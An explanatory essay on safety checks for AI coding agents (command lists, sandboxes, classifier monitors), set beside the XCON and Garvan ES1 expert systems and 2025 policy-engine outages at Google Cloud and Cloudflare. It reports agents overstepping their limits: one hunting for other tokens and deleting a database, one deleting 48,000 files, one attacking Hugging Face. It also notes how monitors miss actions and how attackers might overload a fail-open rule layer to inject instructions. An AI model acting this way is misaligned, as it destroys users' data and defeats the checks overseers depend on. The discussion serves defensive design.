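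A list of permitted commands blocks any command its author did not foresee, but users tire of the resulting prompts and add broad entries. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of the coding agent's active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. These include 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules cover whole programming languages, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command.

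An operating-system sandbox depends less on how a command is worded because it restricts what the command can do. On a Mac, Cursor's sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, and the same limits apply to any program the command starts. But the sandbox also blocks commands that legitimately need wider access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", since each new capability needs its own configuration.

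Service providers can also give agents structured tools. Railway runs a server with a predefined set of them, where the user chooses which projects the agent may reach and no token stays on the computer. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the tools limit only the calls that pass through them, and an agent with a command line and a stray token can call Railway without them. Both kinds of call still reach Railway's servers, so a check there can cover both.

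Prisma, which makes database software, has likewise put a check in the program that carries out commands. The program refuses the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents, but an undetected agent would not face this check. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), describes how supposedly isolated agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack is further evidence that a boundary must cover every route.

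### Lists, sandboxes and a second model

Coding tools now combine these methods. On 29 May 2026, five weeks after the deletion, Cursor introduced Auto-review mode and made it the recommended default. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, a call on the user's list of permitted commands runs immediately. Other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can work within its limits. Everything else goes to a classifier, a small language model that reads the call together with the user's request and decides whether to allow it. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent can try another approach or ask the user.

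The list and the sandbox are fixed rules, but the classifier is not. Cursor warns that the classifier can allow calls the user would have blocked and block calls the user would have allowed. Users who want "deterministic behavior" can choose a mode without the classifier.

Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, works in a similar way. Read-only tool calls and edits to files within the project go ahead without review. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands. It reads the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Anthropic designed the classifier to block, among other behaviours, an agent searching for other tokens after an authentication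 error, which closely resembles what happened at PocketOS.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed about nine (17%) of the unwanted actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Fixed rules at the airline had the same problem with customers' consent.

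Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so asking a person every time may be less safe than it sounds. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It also ran the classifier on the same commands.

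| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers also became less attentive, catching about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own systems.

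Anthropic found a smaller difference in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

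Agents still delete things by mistake. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. People may review requests better when they are rarer and more substantial. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, although some of the rejected plans were surely not what the user had in mind.

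## Two expert systems and the upkeep of their rules

A rule can become wrong without being edited when the policy, tools or records around it change. Rule layers for agents are too new to show how much work this causes over the years, but expert systems have a longer history. These programs, which came into commercial use in the 1980s, apply if-then rules collected from specialists to one narrow task. XCON worked out how to assemble Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers, and its rules became harder to change as their number grew. Garvan ES1 added comments to laboratory reports, and difficulty maintaining it led to a method in which every correction is an exception tied to a stored case.

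### How XCON's rules fired

DEC let customers pick the parts of a computer, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX-11 had about 90 components, and customers often left out something that another part required. Before a factory could build each machine, employees called technical editors had to work out where everything went. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that three attempts to automate this job with conventional programs failed. The fourth attempt was R1, a rule-based program that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started in December 1978. DEC, which later called it XCON, used it regularly from January 1980.

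*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes a program with two memories. Working memory held the order, the machine as configured so far and the current subtask. Rule memory held the if-then rules. In each cycle, an interpreter compared every rule's conditions with working memory, chose one rule whose conditions were all true and carried out its actions. The actions changed working memory, so different rules matched in the next cycle. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each.

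One of McDermott's rules, shortened and reworded, looks like this:

```
IF    the current subtask is to put Unibus modules into backplanes
AND   the program has picked a module to place
AND   that module is a multiplexer terminal interface
AND   it has no panel space yet
AND   a suitable backplane has enough free slots
THEN  switch to the subtask of checking panel space
```

A backplane is a board with slots for modules, and Unibus was DEC's standard for connecting them. This rule only switches the subtask, which makes another group of rules eligible to fire. It doesn't place anything itself. The airline's basic-economy rule, by contrast, reads a call and a record, returns a verdict, and changes nothing that another rule reads.

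When several rules matched at once, the interpreter had to select one. If one rule matched all the facts that another did and some more, the interpreter selected the more specific rule, on the assumption that someone had written it for that special situation. This let developers add an exception without editing the general rule.

### From 250 rules to 6,200

Counts of XCON's rules differ widely because they come from different years. McDermott gives the figures up to 1980. Those for 1982 and 1983 come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online history that draws on a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant and McDermott. Bobrow and colleagues published the 1986 figure, and the last one comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

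| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 |
| September 1979 | about 750 |
| Mid-1980, after a rewrite | about 500 |
| December 1980 | about 850 |
| 1982 | about 2,000 |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 |
| 1986 | about 3,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

XCON probably didn't gain 2,700 rules in a single year. The rule count published in 1986 is so close to the one for November 1983 that it may already have been out of date.

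The first version took about three person-months to build and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had three times as many rules, because special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The experts could not list these situations in advance, but recognised them when they saw a faulty plan. In the early months, discussing one fault usually led to several new rules.

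In October and November 1979, six experts examined XCON's plans for the 50 most recent orders and found 12 mistakes. All were easy to fix, and all but two concerned details that human configurers didn't normally work out. People at DEC then expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right soon. Instead, between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

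That figure overstates the program's errors. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups, including misunderstandings by the person reporting and errors in the data fed to the program. Wrong rules and missing rules were two more groups, together covering roughly 16% of orders. McDermott attributes the disappointment to the size of the test, since 50 orders were a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Reddy and colleagues also tested the four airline rules on 50 tasks, so those rules could have similar gaps.

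By 1986, XCON was configuring more than 97% of VAX-11 orders, according to Bobrow and colleagues. This figure seems to count the orders the program could handle, not the plans that were free of errors. They also report that configuring each order took much less time than before and that the results were more accurate. This helped DEC financially because customers paid only once their machines worked, and a missing part could delay payment.

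XCON needed less than one person-year of work to get through the 1979 test, but turning the prototype into the product of 1986 took more than 50 person-years. Bobrow and colleagues break down the roughly 2,500 rules added along the way. About half improved the program's knowledge of its original job, with slightly under 40% making major refinements and 10% making minor ones. The rest expanded the job. About 35% covered new types of computer, and about 15% extended the task to matters such as laying out cables.

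Some of the new rules met requirements that nobody had thought to mention. Adding missing parts to incomplete orders was one of the main reasons for building XCON, but in July 1980 a factory manager complained about it. About 20% of orders were incomplete. The factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so the technicians could not use a plan for the complete machine. The developers added about 50 rules to make the program configure such orders a second time, leaving out any parts that needed a missing part.

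### Why the rules became harder to change

In 1987, Soloway and colleagues judged XCON's performance satisfactory but found the program increasingly difficult to change. About half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, which is about 12 every working day.

New products caused much of this work. DEC supported 420 components for the VAX-11/780 in May 1979, and by November 1983 XCON's database described 5,500, including parts for other computers. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues built a similar program for AT&T's telephone equipment, described in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993). Some of this equipment changed almost as fast as DEC's products, for which they quote a rate of 40–50% a year. They found the timing of the changes harder to deal with than the amount, because the product designers set the schedule. If the rules for a new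 feature weren't ready when it went on sale, nobody could order it through the program.

Frequent changes to XCON's rules were hard to manage because the rules depended on one another in ways that a maintainer couldn't see by reading them. For example, one rule might put a module into the first free slot, while a second rule with the same conditions, plus the condition that the module is a multiplexer without panel space, checks the panel first. When such a multiplexer comes up, both rules match, and the system applies the second because it is more specific.

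If a maintainer adds a condition to the general rule, such as requiring spare capacity in the power supply, each rule matches a fact that the other doesn't, and the preference for the more specific rule no longer decides between them. The interpreter then falls back on its other criteria and may place the module before checking the panel. The edit has introduced a fault in how the system handles multiplexers, even though multiplexers don't appear in the edited rule.

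Every rule that fired also changed working memory, so a new rule could trigger others or prevent them from firing. Bobrow and colleagues note that correcting a fault sometimes meant redesigning a whole set of rules because of interactions with earlier ones. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, add that large rule bases seldom specify what each rule is for. A maintainer has to work out whether a rule is meant to place a part, prevent a conflict or only start the next subtask, and may easily guess wrong.

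McDermott's 1981 account is more favourable to rules. In late 1980, his group added about 100 rules that let customers impose their own constraints, and it hardly had to change the existing ones. Adding rules therefore seems to have been easier than changing them. But adding rules over time also made the program needlessly complicated. When the group rewrote XCON in 1980, it expected clearer code and was surprised that the new version had 500 rules instead of 750, even though it could do more. About 150 of the old rules had duplicated others, handled separately cases that one general rule could cover, or done easy things in a roundabout way. McDermott concluded that developers have to build such a program piece by piece, that this makes its knowledge "convoluted", and that one rewrite would probably not be enough.

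DEC rewrote XCON again, this time in RIME, a new rule language meant to make maintenance easier. Wright and colleagues, citing a 1988 account by Bachant, report that the project divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise, because the product range had become too complex for one person. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version while DEC was still writing it, so they evaluated its potential, not its upkeep over years. Yen and colleagues addressed the hidden ordering more directly with their own language, CLASP. Each rule names the operation it performs, and the programmer states how the system should choose when several ways of performing it apply. They demonstrated the benefits on a simple example, which is weak evidence that CLASP would help with a rule base of XCON's size.

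### Garvan ES1 and its stored cases

Garvan ES1 had the smaller task of adding clinical comments to patients' biochemistry reports to help their general practitioners interpret the results (Richards, 2009, *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*). It was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use, and its staff maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989.

Paul Compton and Bob Jansen argued from this experience that experts who are asked to explain a conclusion make up a justification for the case at hand rather than describe how they reached it. A pathologist who has commented on a report, for example, can point to a few features that support the comment. That justification may be adequate for that report but wrong for others. If an engineer turns it into a general rule, the rule will sooner or later fire on a case that the pathologist did not have in mind.

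The maintainers therefore kept every case that had led them to change the system's knowledge, and called these cornerstone cases. After each further change, they reran all of them to check that the old conclusions still held. Programmers call this regression testing. It detects damage after an edit, but a maintainer still has to find an edit that fixes the new case without spoiling the old ones. That can take many attempts in a large set of interacting rules.

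### An exception for the toad

Ripple-down rules, a method Compton and Jansen proposed in 1988, make the check part of adding a rule. Richards uses animals as an example. The system starts with a default rule that is always true and gives no useful answer. An expert then describes a frog, which croaks and reproduces in water, and picks croaking as the feature that identifies it. The next animal is a leopard, which growls, has black spots and suckles its young. It doesn't croak, so the expert adds a second rule, for animals that fail the first, that an animal with black spots is a leopard. The system stores each animal with the rule it prompted.

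Then comes a toad, which croaks, has black spots and short back legs, and reproduces in water. The first rule matches, so the system calls it a frog and never tests the leopard rule. The expert rejects this answer. The system compares the toad with the stored frog, and the expert has to choose a feature that distinguishes them, such as the short back legs. The result is an exception attached to the frog rule:

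```
Rule 0: always -> no conclusion
    Rule 1: croaks -> frog                      (stored case: frog)
        EXCEPT Rule 3: short back legs -> toad  (stored case: toad)
    ELSE Rule 2: black spots -> leopard         (stored case: leopard)
```

The system still classifies the stored frog as a frog, because the exception's condition is false for it. The exception can't affect the leopard, because the system checks it only for animals that croak. In XCON, a more specific rule could also override a general one, but the interpreter recomputed that relationship in every cycle, and any edit could disrupt it. Here the relationship is part of the structure, so an expert can add an exception without knowing the rest of the rules.

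The protection covers only stored cases. Suppose the system correctly identified a frog with short back legs last year. Nobody stored that case, because it led to no change in the rules, and the system would now classify the frog as a toad. The expert can repair this with an exception to the exception, but only after someone notices the error.

The method would also suit the airline's basic-economy clause. A first rule might block every update to a basic-economy reservation, with a forbidden flight change as its stored case. When the rule wrongly blocks a customer who only wants to upgrade the cabin, the developer adds an exception for updates that leave the flights unchanged, and stores the blocked call with a copy of the reservation. The rule still blocks the forbidden change because it doesn't meet the exception's condition. The stored calls would guard against later mistakes in the same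 rule, much as replaying recorded agent runs can.

### What exceptions cost

The Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System (PEIRS) succeeded Garvan ES1 and was the first system built from ripple-down rules to enter routine use. In such a system, experts can correct a wrong comment during their normal work, with little or no help from an engineer. DEC's maintainers, by comparison, needed an average of three months to become proficient in XCON's language. Richards credits the simplicity of ripple-down rules with making the method a commercial success when many other approaches to expert systems failed.

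The drawback is that rules accumulate. In the pure form of the method, nobody deletes or edits a rule, so an overly general rule stays in place and gathers exceptions, which make its meaning harder to understand. To learn when the system recognises a panther, a reader must combine conditions from along the path to that conclusion: the animal doesn't croak, it has black spots, and its colour is black. The method also never prompts the kind of consolidation that removed a third of XCON's rules in 1980.

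The other drawback is redundancy. Richards extends the example to five animals, for which the system needs five rules besides the default. If the expert later wants it to also report whether each animal is an amphibian or a mammal, each of those rules needs an exception that gives a combined answer, which doubles the total to ten. According to Richards, the redundancy grows exponentially if experts keep adding new kinds of conclusion.

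A later version of the method lets one case have several conclusions and handles the same cases with eight rules, because a single rule can identify all amphibians. But it tests every branch, so the toad now also matches the black-spots rule, and the expert must add an exception to stop the system from calling it a leopard. The better structure depends on how much the expert knows at the start. If the expert had planned from the beginning to report both the animal and its type, the original version would have needed five rules and the later one six. The order of the cases also matters, because if the toad had come before the leopard, the expert might have written a narrower leopard rule that needed no exception.

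### Nine years of security rules

Rules that only flag or forbid something might need less attention than XCON's, which had to assemble a whole computer. Security teams have written thousands of such rules. A detection rule raises an alert when a suspicious pattern appears in a computer's logs, such as an unusual program starting PowerShell, the Windows command language. Like a rule in a rule layer, it can err in both directions, by missing an attack or by raising a false alarm.

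In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) traced 6,859 of these rules through their full public histories. About 4,200 came from Sigma, a community project, and the rest from a collection curated by the software company Splunk. The researchers converted each version into a tree of conditions to ignore changes in formatting or documentation. Only about 9% of the 146,566 revisions changed a rule's conditions. Even so, 56% of the rules had their conditions changed at least once, and the median among those rules was two changes.

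Rules with at least three years of history show how long the work goes on.

| | Sigma | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with at least three years of history | 3,250 | 2,083 |
| Conditions never changed | 32.7% | 38.0% |
| Conditions changed more than two years after creation | 30.1% | 31.6% |

These rules changed more slowly than XCON's did at DEC. About one in three went three years without a change, whereas only one in eight of XCON's would have if a random half had changed each year. The real share at DEC was probably higher, because changes tend to hit the same rules repeatedly. Counting changes in a public collection may also understate the work, because companies adjust the rules again for their own networks.

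The late changes matter most for anyone who hopes to write a rule once and leave it alone. One Splunk rule looks for attackers who move from one machine to another by starting PowerShell remotely. The original rule had no exceptions, and nobody changed its conditions for ten quarters. Then a maintainer excluded a common software deployment tool that had kept triggering the rule, and the rule changed three more times in the next seven quarters. A later revision also exempted some normal uses of a Windows service program.

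Many rules don't seem to reach a stable form. More than half of those that changed had conditions both added and removed. To find out why, Long and Evans had GPT-5 compare successive versions and infer the purpose of each change, and people checked some of its answers. By this measure, roughly a quarter to a third of rules alternated between edits meant to catch more attacks and edits meant to reduce false alarms. The inferred purposes are less certain than the counts of changes, but they fit the trade-off between missed violations and false blocks.

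Maintainers also made mistakes. A Splunk rule for Amazon's cloud looks for someone who creates an access key for another person's account. Nine times, maintainers changed the structure of the rule's conditions and then restored it in the next revision. Most of these reversals happened because they wavered between two names for the same field or two equivalent ways to write the comparison. But one rewrite accidentally inverted the condition, and three years after the first reversals, a typo added a stray word that log entries then had to contain to match. Testing the rule against a single stored log entry that it should match would probably have exposed both errors before release.

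### How far the comparison with agents holds

Rule layers for agents face most of the same pressures. An airline changes its fares, a cloud provider adds a new way to delete storage, and customers bring situations that a policy didn't cover because its writers hadn't foreseen them. The records that rules depend on can also be wrong. Incorrect component descriptions caused about a fifth of XCON's problem reports in 1980, and KubeDojo reports that missing descriptions remained a problem after missing rules had become rare.

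The main difference between XCON and a rule layer is that XCON had to produce the whole answer. McDermott originally planned for some rules to propose each step and others to accept or reject it, but the second kind proved unnecessary because, with enough knowledge, the program could choose correctly the first time. In an agent with a rule layer, the model proposes each step and the rules only accept or reject it, as in the plan McDermott abandoned. A missing rule in XCON could leave a computer without a cable, whereas an airline can start with one rule about cancellations and leave everything else to the agent. At XCON's rate of change, four airline rules would need two updates a year.

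But checking does not always take less work than producing. The AT&T program that Wright and colleagues describe could generate an equipment list or verify one that a customer had drawn up, and it used the same product knowledge for both. A program needs nearly all the knowledge of what makes a configuration correct to confirm that one is entirely correct. A rule layer stays small because it checks only a few conditions.

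This makes gaps harder to notice. A supervisor examined XCON's plans before assembly, and a technician who couldn't fit a board knew something was wrong. When an agent issues a forbidden refund that no rule covers, no error appears, so nobody files a report. Maintainers of a rule layer may therefore have fewer rules to look after but less warning when one is missing or out of date. False blocks are easier to find, because the layer can log every refusal and customers complain.

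Rule layers can also avoid XCON's hidden ordering, provided that their rules can only block. If $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the rules and $c$ is a call, then

$$c \text{ is blocked} \iff g_i(c) = \text{reject for at least one } i$$

The order of the rules doesn't affect this verdict. For any given call and state, a new rule can add a block but can't remove one, so a developer can test it separately. The rules are no longer independent once one can also grant permission, for example by letting a supervisor override a block, because someone must then decide which rule wins. Even rules that only block can affect each other through the agent, which may respond to one refusal with a different call that no rule covers.

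A faulty change to a rule layer can also do damage faster than one could at DEC. People checked XCON's plans before anyone built a machine, so they had time to catch a bad rule. A rule layer acts on live requests, so a bad rule may affect every user within seconds, as happened when faults in policy checks disrupted Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025.

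## Outages that began in policy checks: Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025

Large online services often keep their rules separate from the software that enforces them, an approach called policy-as-code. Developers store the rules as data or short scripts, and one engine checks every request against them, so staff can change a rule without releasing new software. Google Cloud and Cloudflare both check requests this way. In 2025, a routine change to stored rules or settings crashed the engine at each company, and even requests that broke no rule failed.

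### Why companies keep rules as data

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors and filter out attacks. According to Cloudflare (2025), each of its rules has a filter, which selects some of the traffic, and an action, such as "block", "log" or "skip". The airline's rules could work in a similar way. A developer could store the time limit for free cancellations as a record instead of writing it into a Python function:

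```
{ "tool": "cancel_reservation", "free_for_hours": 24 }
```

The engine would then compare each booking's age with the stored number. If the airline extended the limit to 48 hours, someone would edit the record, and the new limit would apply to every agent from its next call.

Security companies need this speed because attackers start exploiting a newly published flaw before website owners have installed the fix. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) reports that Cloudflare's firewall team handled 476 requests to change its rules in 60 days, about one every three hours. Cloudflare's distribution system delivered 99% of changes to all of the company's servers worldwide within 2.29 seconds.

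Mistakes spread just as quickly. In July 2019, a Cloudflare team released a rule in a test mode that records matches but blocks nothing. Servers still had to evaluate the rule on live traffic, and it contained a badly written text pattern. The program that searches for such patterns tries one way of dividing up the text and, if that fails, tries another. A simplified version of the pattern takes 23 steps to match the three characters `x=x`, and 555 steps when 20 x's follow the equals sign. The rule drove Cloudflare's processors worldwide to nearly 100% usage, and its service went down for 27 minutes. The company had tested whether its rules blocked the right requests, but not how much processing they needed. It promised to release future rules in stages, except during active attacks.

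### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

At Google Cloud, a program called Service Control checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota, the amount of a service the customer may use. Google runs copies in every region, and they read their policies from a regional database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies each policy change to all these databases almost instantly.

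Google's full incident report, which a customer reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to code for a new quota check that Google added on 29 May. The code did not handle missing values, but the faulty part never ran during the region-by-region release because no existing policy used the new check. The code also had no feature flag, a setting that lets developers turn on new code for a few projects at a time.

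A made-up check shows how small such a fault can be:

```
policy = read_policy(request.customer)
if usage(request.customer) >= policy.limit:
    return REJECT
return ALLOW
```

This works as long as every policy has a limit. If the limit is blank, the program has nothing to compare the usage with, and it crashes.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a policy with blank fields, which reached every region within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and read them again. Running a separate copy of Service Control in each region normally keeps a fault local, but every copy received the same data.

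Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. The developers had included a "red button" that could switch off the new check, and engineers finished applying it worldwide within 40 minutes of the start of the outage. Smaller regions recovered first, but us-central1, a large region in Iowa, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database.

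Programs can avoid such a rush with randomised exponential backoff. After its $n$-th failed attempt, a program waits a random time of up to, say, $2^n$ seconds, which spreads out the retries. Service Control didn't do this, so engineers had to slow down the restarts and send some traffic to other databases.

In its preliminary report, Google (2025) says the disruption lasted three hours in total and affected more than 70 Google Cloud products, as well as Gmail, Calendar and Meet. Rented machines that were already running kept working. The outage also took down Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

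Google says it would have caught the fault in staging if it had used a feature flag. Even if its tests had missed the fault, a flag would probably have limited the damage. If Google had turned on the new check in only one region, the blank policy could have crashed Service Control only there.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's outage began with an attempt to protect its customers from a serious flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw had become public that week. Cloudflare's firewall holds the body of each request in memory while it looks for attacks, but it had room for only 128 KB. Engineers began gradually raising this limit to 1 MB, then noticed that an internal tool for testing new rules couldn't handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so they decided to turn it off.

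To do this, they used a killswitch, which quickly disables a misbehaving rule. Killswitch commands reach every server within seconds instead of rolling out in stages. The engineers followed the standard procedure, and the killswitch had worked before. But the test rules were in a separate list, which the engine evaluated through a rule with the action "execute", and nobody had ever used the killswitch on a rule with that action.

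In simplified form, the engine did the following:

```
First pass, for each rule that matches the request:
    if the killswitch is on for this rule, skip it
    otherwise carry out its action and create a record of the outcome

Second pass, for each of those rules:
    if its action is "execute", add the other list's results to its record
```

The first pass correctly skipped the disabled rule, so it created no record for it. In the second pass, the engine tried to add results to the missing record because the rule's action was "execute". The program stopped, and the server returned an error instead of the website.

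The bug had gone unnoticed for years. It affected customers who used both Cloudflare's older proxy, the program that handles each request, and its managed firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic. Errors began at 08:47 UTC, automated alerts followed within three minutes, and engineers had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12.

A longer outage had hit Cloudflare on 18 November. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the company's servers receive a new file every few minutes, listing the request features that a machine-learning model uses to recognise bots. A change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates, taking it from about 60 features to more than the 200 the software allowed. The newer proxy returned errors, and about three hours passed before most traffic flowed normally. The older proxy kept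 running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors.

Cloudflare points out that strongly typed languages such as Rust prevent errors like the one in December, and that its newer proxy, written in Rust, was unaffected. In November, though, the newer proxy was the one that crashed, because its code did not handle an oversized file. A strongly typed language prevents some mistakes, but developers still have to decide what the program should do with unexpected input.

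Two outages in three weeks are weak evidence that Cloudflare had become less reliable. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) illustrates this with plane crashes. If 12 independent crashes fell at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month would be about 1 in 19,000, so it would be normal for some months to have several.

### Staged code, instant rules

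| | Google, 12 June | Cloudflare, 18 November | Cloudflare, 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Policy with blank fields | Oversized bot-detection file | Killswitch on test rules |
| Release | Worldwide in seconds | Worldwide, every few minutes | Worldwide in seconds |
| What the code assumed | Every field has a value | At most 200 features | Every "execute" rule has run |
| Main disruption | 3 hours | About 3 hours | 25 minutes |

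Both companies release software in stages. Cloudflare starts with its own employees, moves on to customers with free accounts, and can reverse a release automatically if errors rise. In *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare admits that it had not applied this method to configuration, the stored settings and data that control how its software behaves.

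The distinction makes little sense for a rule engine, because a new rule can make the engine run code that has never run before. Google released its quota check in stages, but no stage tested the code with the kind of policy that would crash it. Testers could have covered this case with a policy whose fields were all blank. Cloudflare also had few cases to test. Its report names four actions, and a killswitch is either on or off, so there are only eight combinations.

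A blank quota field stopped people from using Gmail, though nobody at either company had decided that it should. Every request had to pass through the engines, so they failed closed, refusing requests when the check broke. Complete mediation closes the gaps that let the PocketOS agent delete a database, but it also exposes every request to faults in the check.

Emergency switches carry a similar risk. Cloudflare started an outage by using its killswitch, the same kind of tool that Google had used to end its outage. Surfing Complexity still favours killswitches, arguing that systems will eventually behave unexpectedly, but warns that each reliability feature adds complexity and can fail in new ways. A company can reduce this risk by testing its switches on every type of rule before it needs them.

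### What the companies changed

Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default. It also promised to copy data around the world in steps, with time to detect faults, and to redesign Service Control so that requests can continue when one check fails.

Google had a related problem eight months later in a service that filters unsafe content for all its Gemini models. On 27 February 2026, according to Google Cloud, a configuration change caused the filter to lose capacity on certain requests, and customers received errors for nearly two hours. The outage also affected Dialogflow CX and Agent Assist, two Google products for customer service. Configuration changes were evidently still a weak point, although the outage does not show that Google broke its promises, because the filter was a different system from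 Service Control. Google then added mandatory validation to its release process.

Cloudflare called its plan "Code Orange: Fail Small" and set a deadline of the end of March 2026. The plan covered staged configuration changes, better error handling, and faster emergency access for engineers. In both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems had kept engineers from some of the tools they needed.

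The plan itself led to an outage on 20 February 2026. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new program meant to replace the risky manual process of removing internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The program requested the addresses awaiting deletion from a server but left the value of the deletion setting blank. The server therefore treated the request as one for all addresses, and the program began to delete them. Because it worked through the list gradually, it had removed only about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Restoring everything took until late that evening.

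A blank value crashed the check at Google, while Cloudflare's server accepted one and treated it as "everything", which did more harm than a crash would have. Code that continues after an error is therefore safer only if someone has decided what a missing value should mean. Cloudflare also planned an automatic stop for deletions that happen too quickly or affect too many addresses. A rule layer could use a similar limit to stop an agent that is deleting files in bulk.

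Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work in April 2026, slightly late. Most internal configuration changes now go out in stages through a new system called Snapstone, which monitors errors and reverses bad changes automatically. If a server can't read a new configuration, it keeps the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no old version is available, each product fails open or closed, as decided in advance. More than 200 employees practised the emergency procedures on 7 April. Cloudflare also wrote its engineering standards as short rules, and AI reviewers flag any code that departs from them.

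Cloudflare writes that this work would have prevented both global outages. That is plausible, because both changes caused errors as soon as they reached the servers, so monitoring would have detected the problem at an early stage. Delayed faults are harder to catch this way, as with Google's code, which appeared to work for two weeks before a policy triggered the crash. Keeping the last working configuration would have helped more in November, when the new file was bad, than in December, when the server could read the new setting but crashed while acting on it.

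Developers can release an agent's rules in similar stages. They could first run a new rule on recorded calls, then have it only log what it would block on live calls, and then enforce it for a small share of sessions. A developer who reviewed such a log for the airline's faulty baggage rule could have removed the rule before it refused any customers. But the 2019 outage shows that even a rule that only logs can overload the system. Staging also delays protection for most users, which is why Cloudflare wanted an exception for active attacks.

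### Open or closed when the check is down

Google and Cloudflare both want more of their checks to fail open, which makes sense for quotas. If Google had stopped checking quotas for three hours, some customers would have used more than their allowance, which is much less harmful than refusing valid requests around the world.

The argument is weaker for checks that keep strangers out. On the day of Google's outage, Cloudflare lost a storage system that depended partly on an outside cloud provider. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, do not name the provider, but Cloudflare's outage began within minutes of Google's. Cloudflare Access, which controls who can log in to a company's internal applications, could no longer fetch its policies or users' identities. It failed closed by design and refused every login that required an identity. If it had failed open,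 a storage fault could have let anyone into customers' internal systems.

During the same outage, Cloudflare did the opposite with Turnstile, which checks that a website's visitor is human. Engineers switched off part of the check, accepting a small loss of security to avoid blocking everyone. Bots still couldn't pass the test itself, but a visitor who had passed could use the resulting token more than once, and an attacker might have exploited this.

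The firewall outage in December is a harder case. Failing open would have kept the affected websites online but exposed them for 25 minutes in a week when attackers had a new flaw to exploit. A shop that had already repaired its software might prefer to stay online, while a clinic with unrepaired software and patient records might prefer to be offline. Cloudflare's December report suggests that some services will let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

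For an agent, the choice depends on how often it attempts violations and how much they cost. Let $v$ be the share of proposed calls that are violations, $h$ the average harm of a violation, and $d$ the average cost of refusing a permitted call. While the rule layer is down, failing open costs $vh$ per call and failing closed costs $(1-v)d$. Failing closed is therefore better when

$$\frac{h}{d} > \frac{1-v}{v}$$

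If 2% of calls are violations, failing closed is justified only when a violation does more than 49 times as much harm as refusing a permitted call. If a better model attempts violations in only 0.2% of calls, the threshold rises to 499 times. So for ordinary mistakes, the case for failing open gets stronger as agents improve.

Attackers change the calculation because $v$ doesn't stay constant. Attackers who know that a rule layer fails open have a reason to overload it and then plant their instructions while nothing is checking the agent's calls, so the share of violations would be highest when the layer is down. Failing closed removes this incentive, although an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service can still crash the layer to stop all work.

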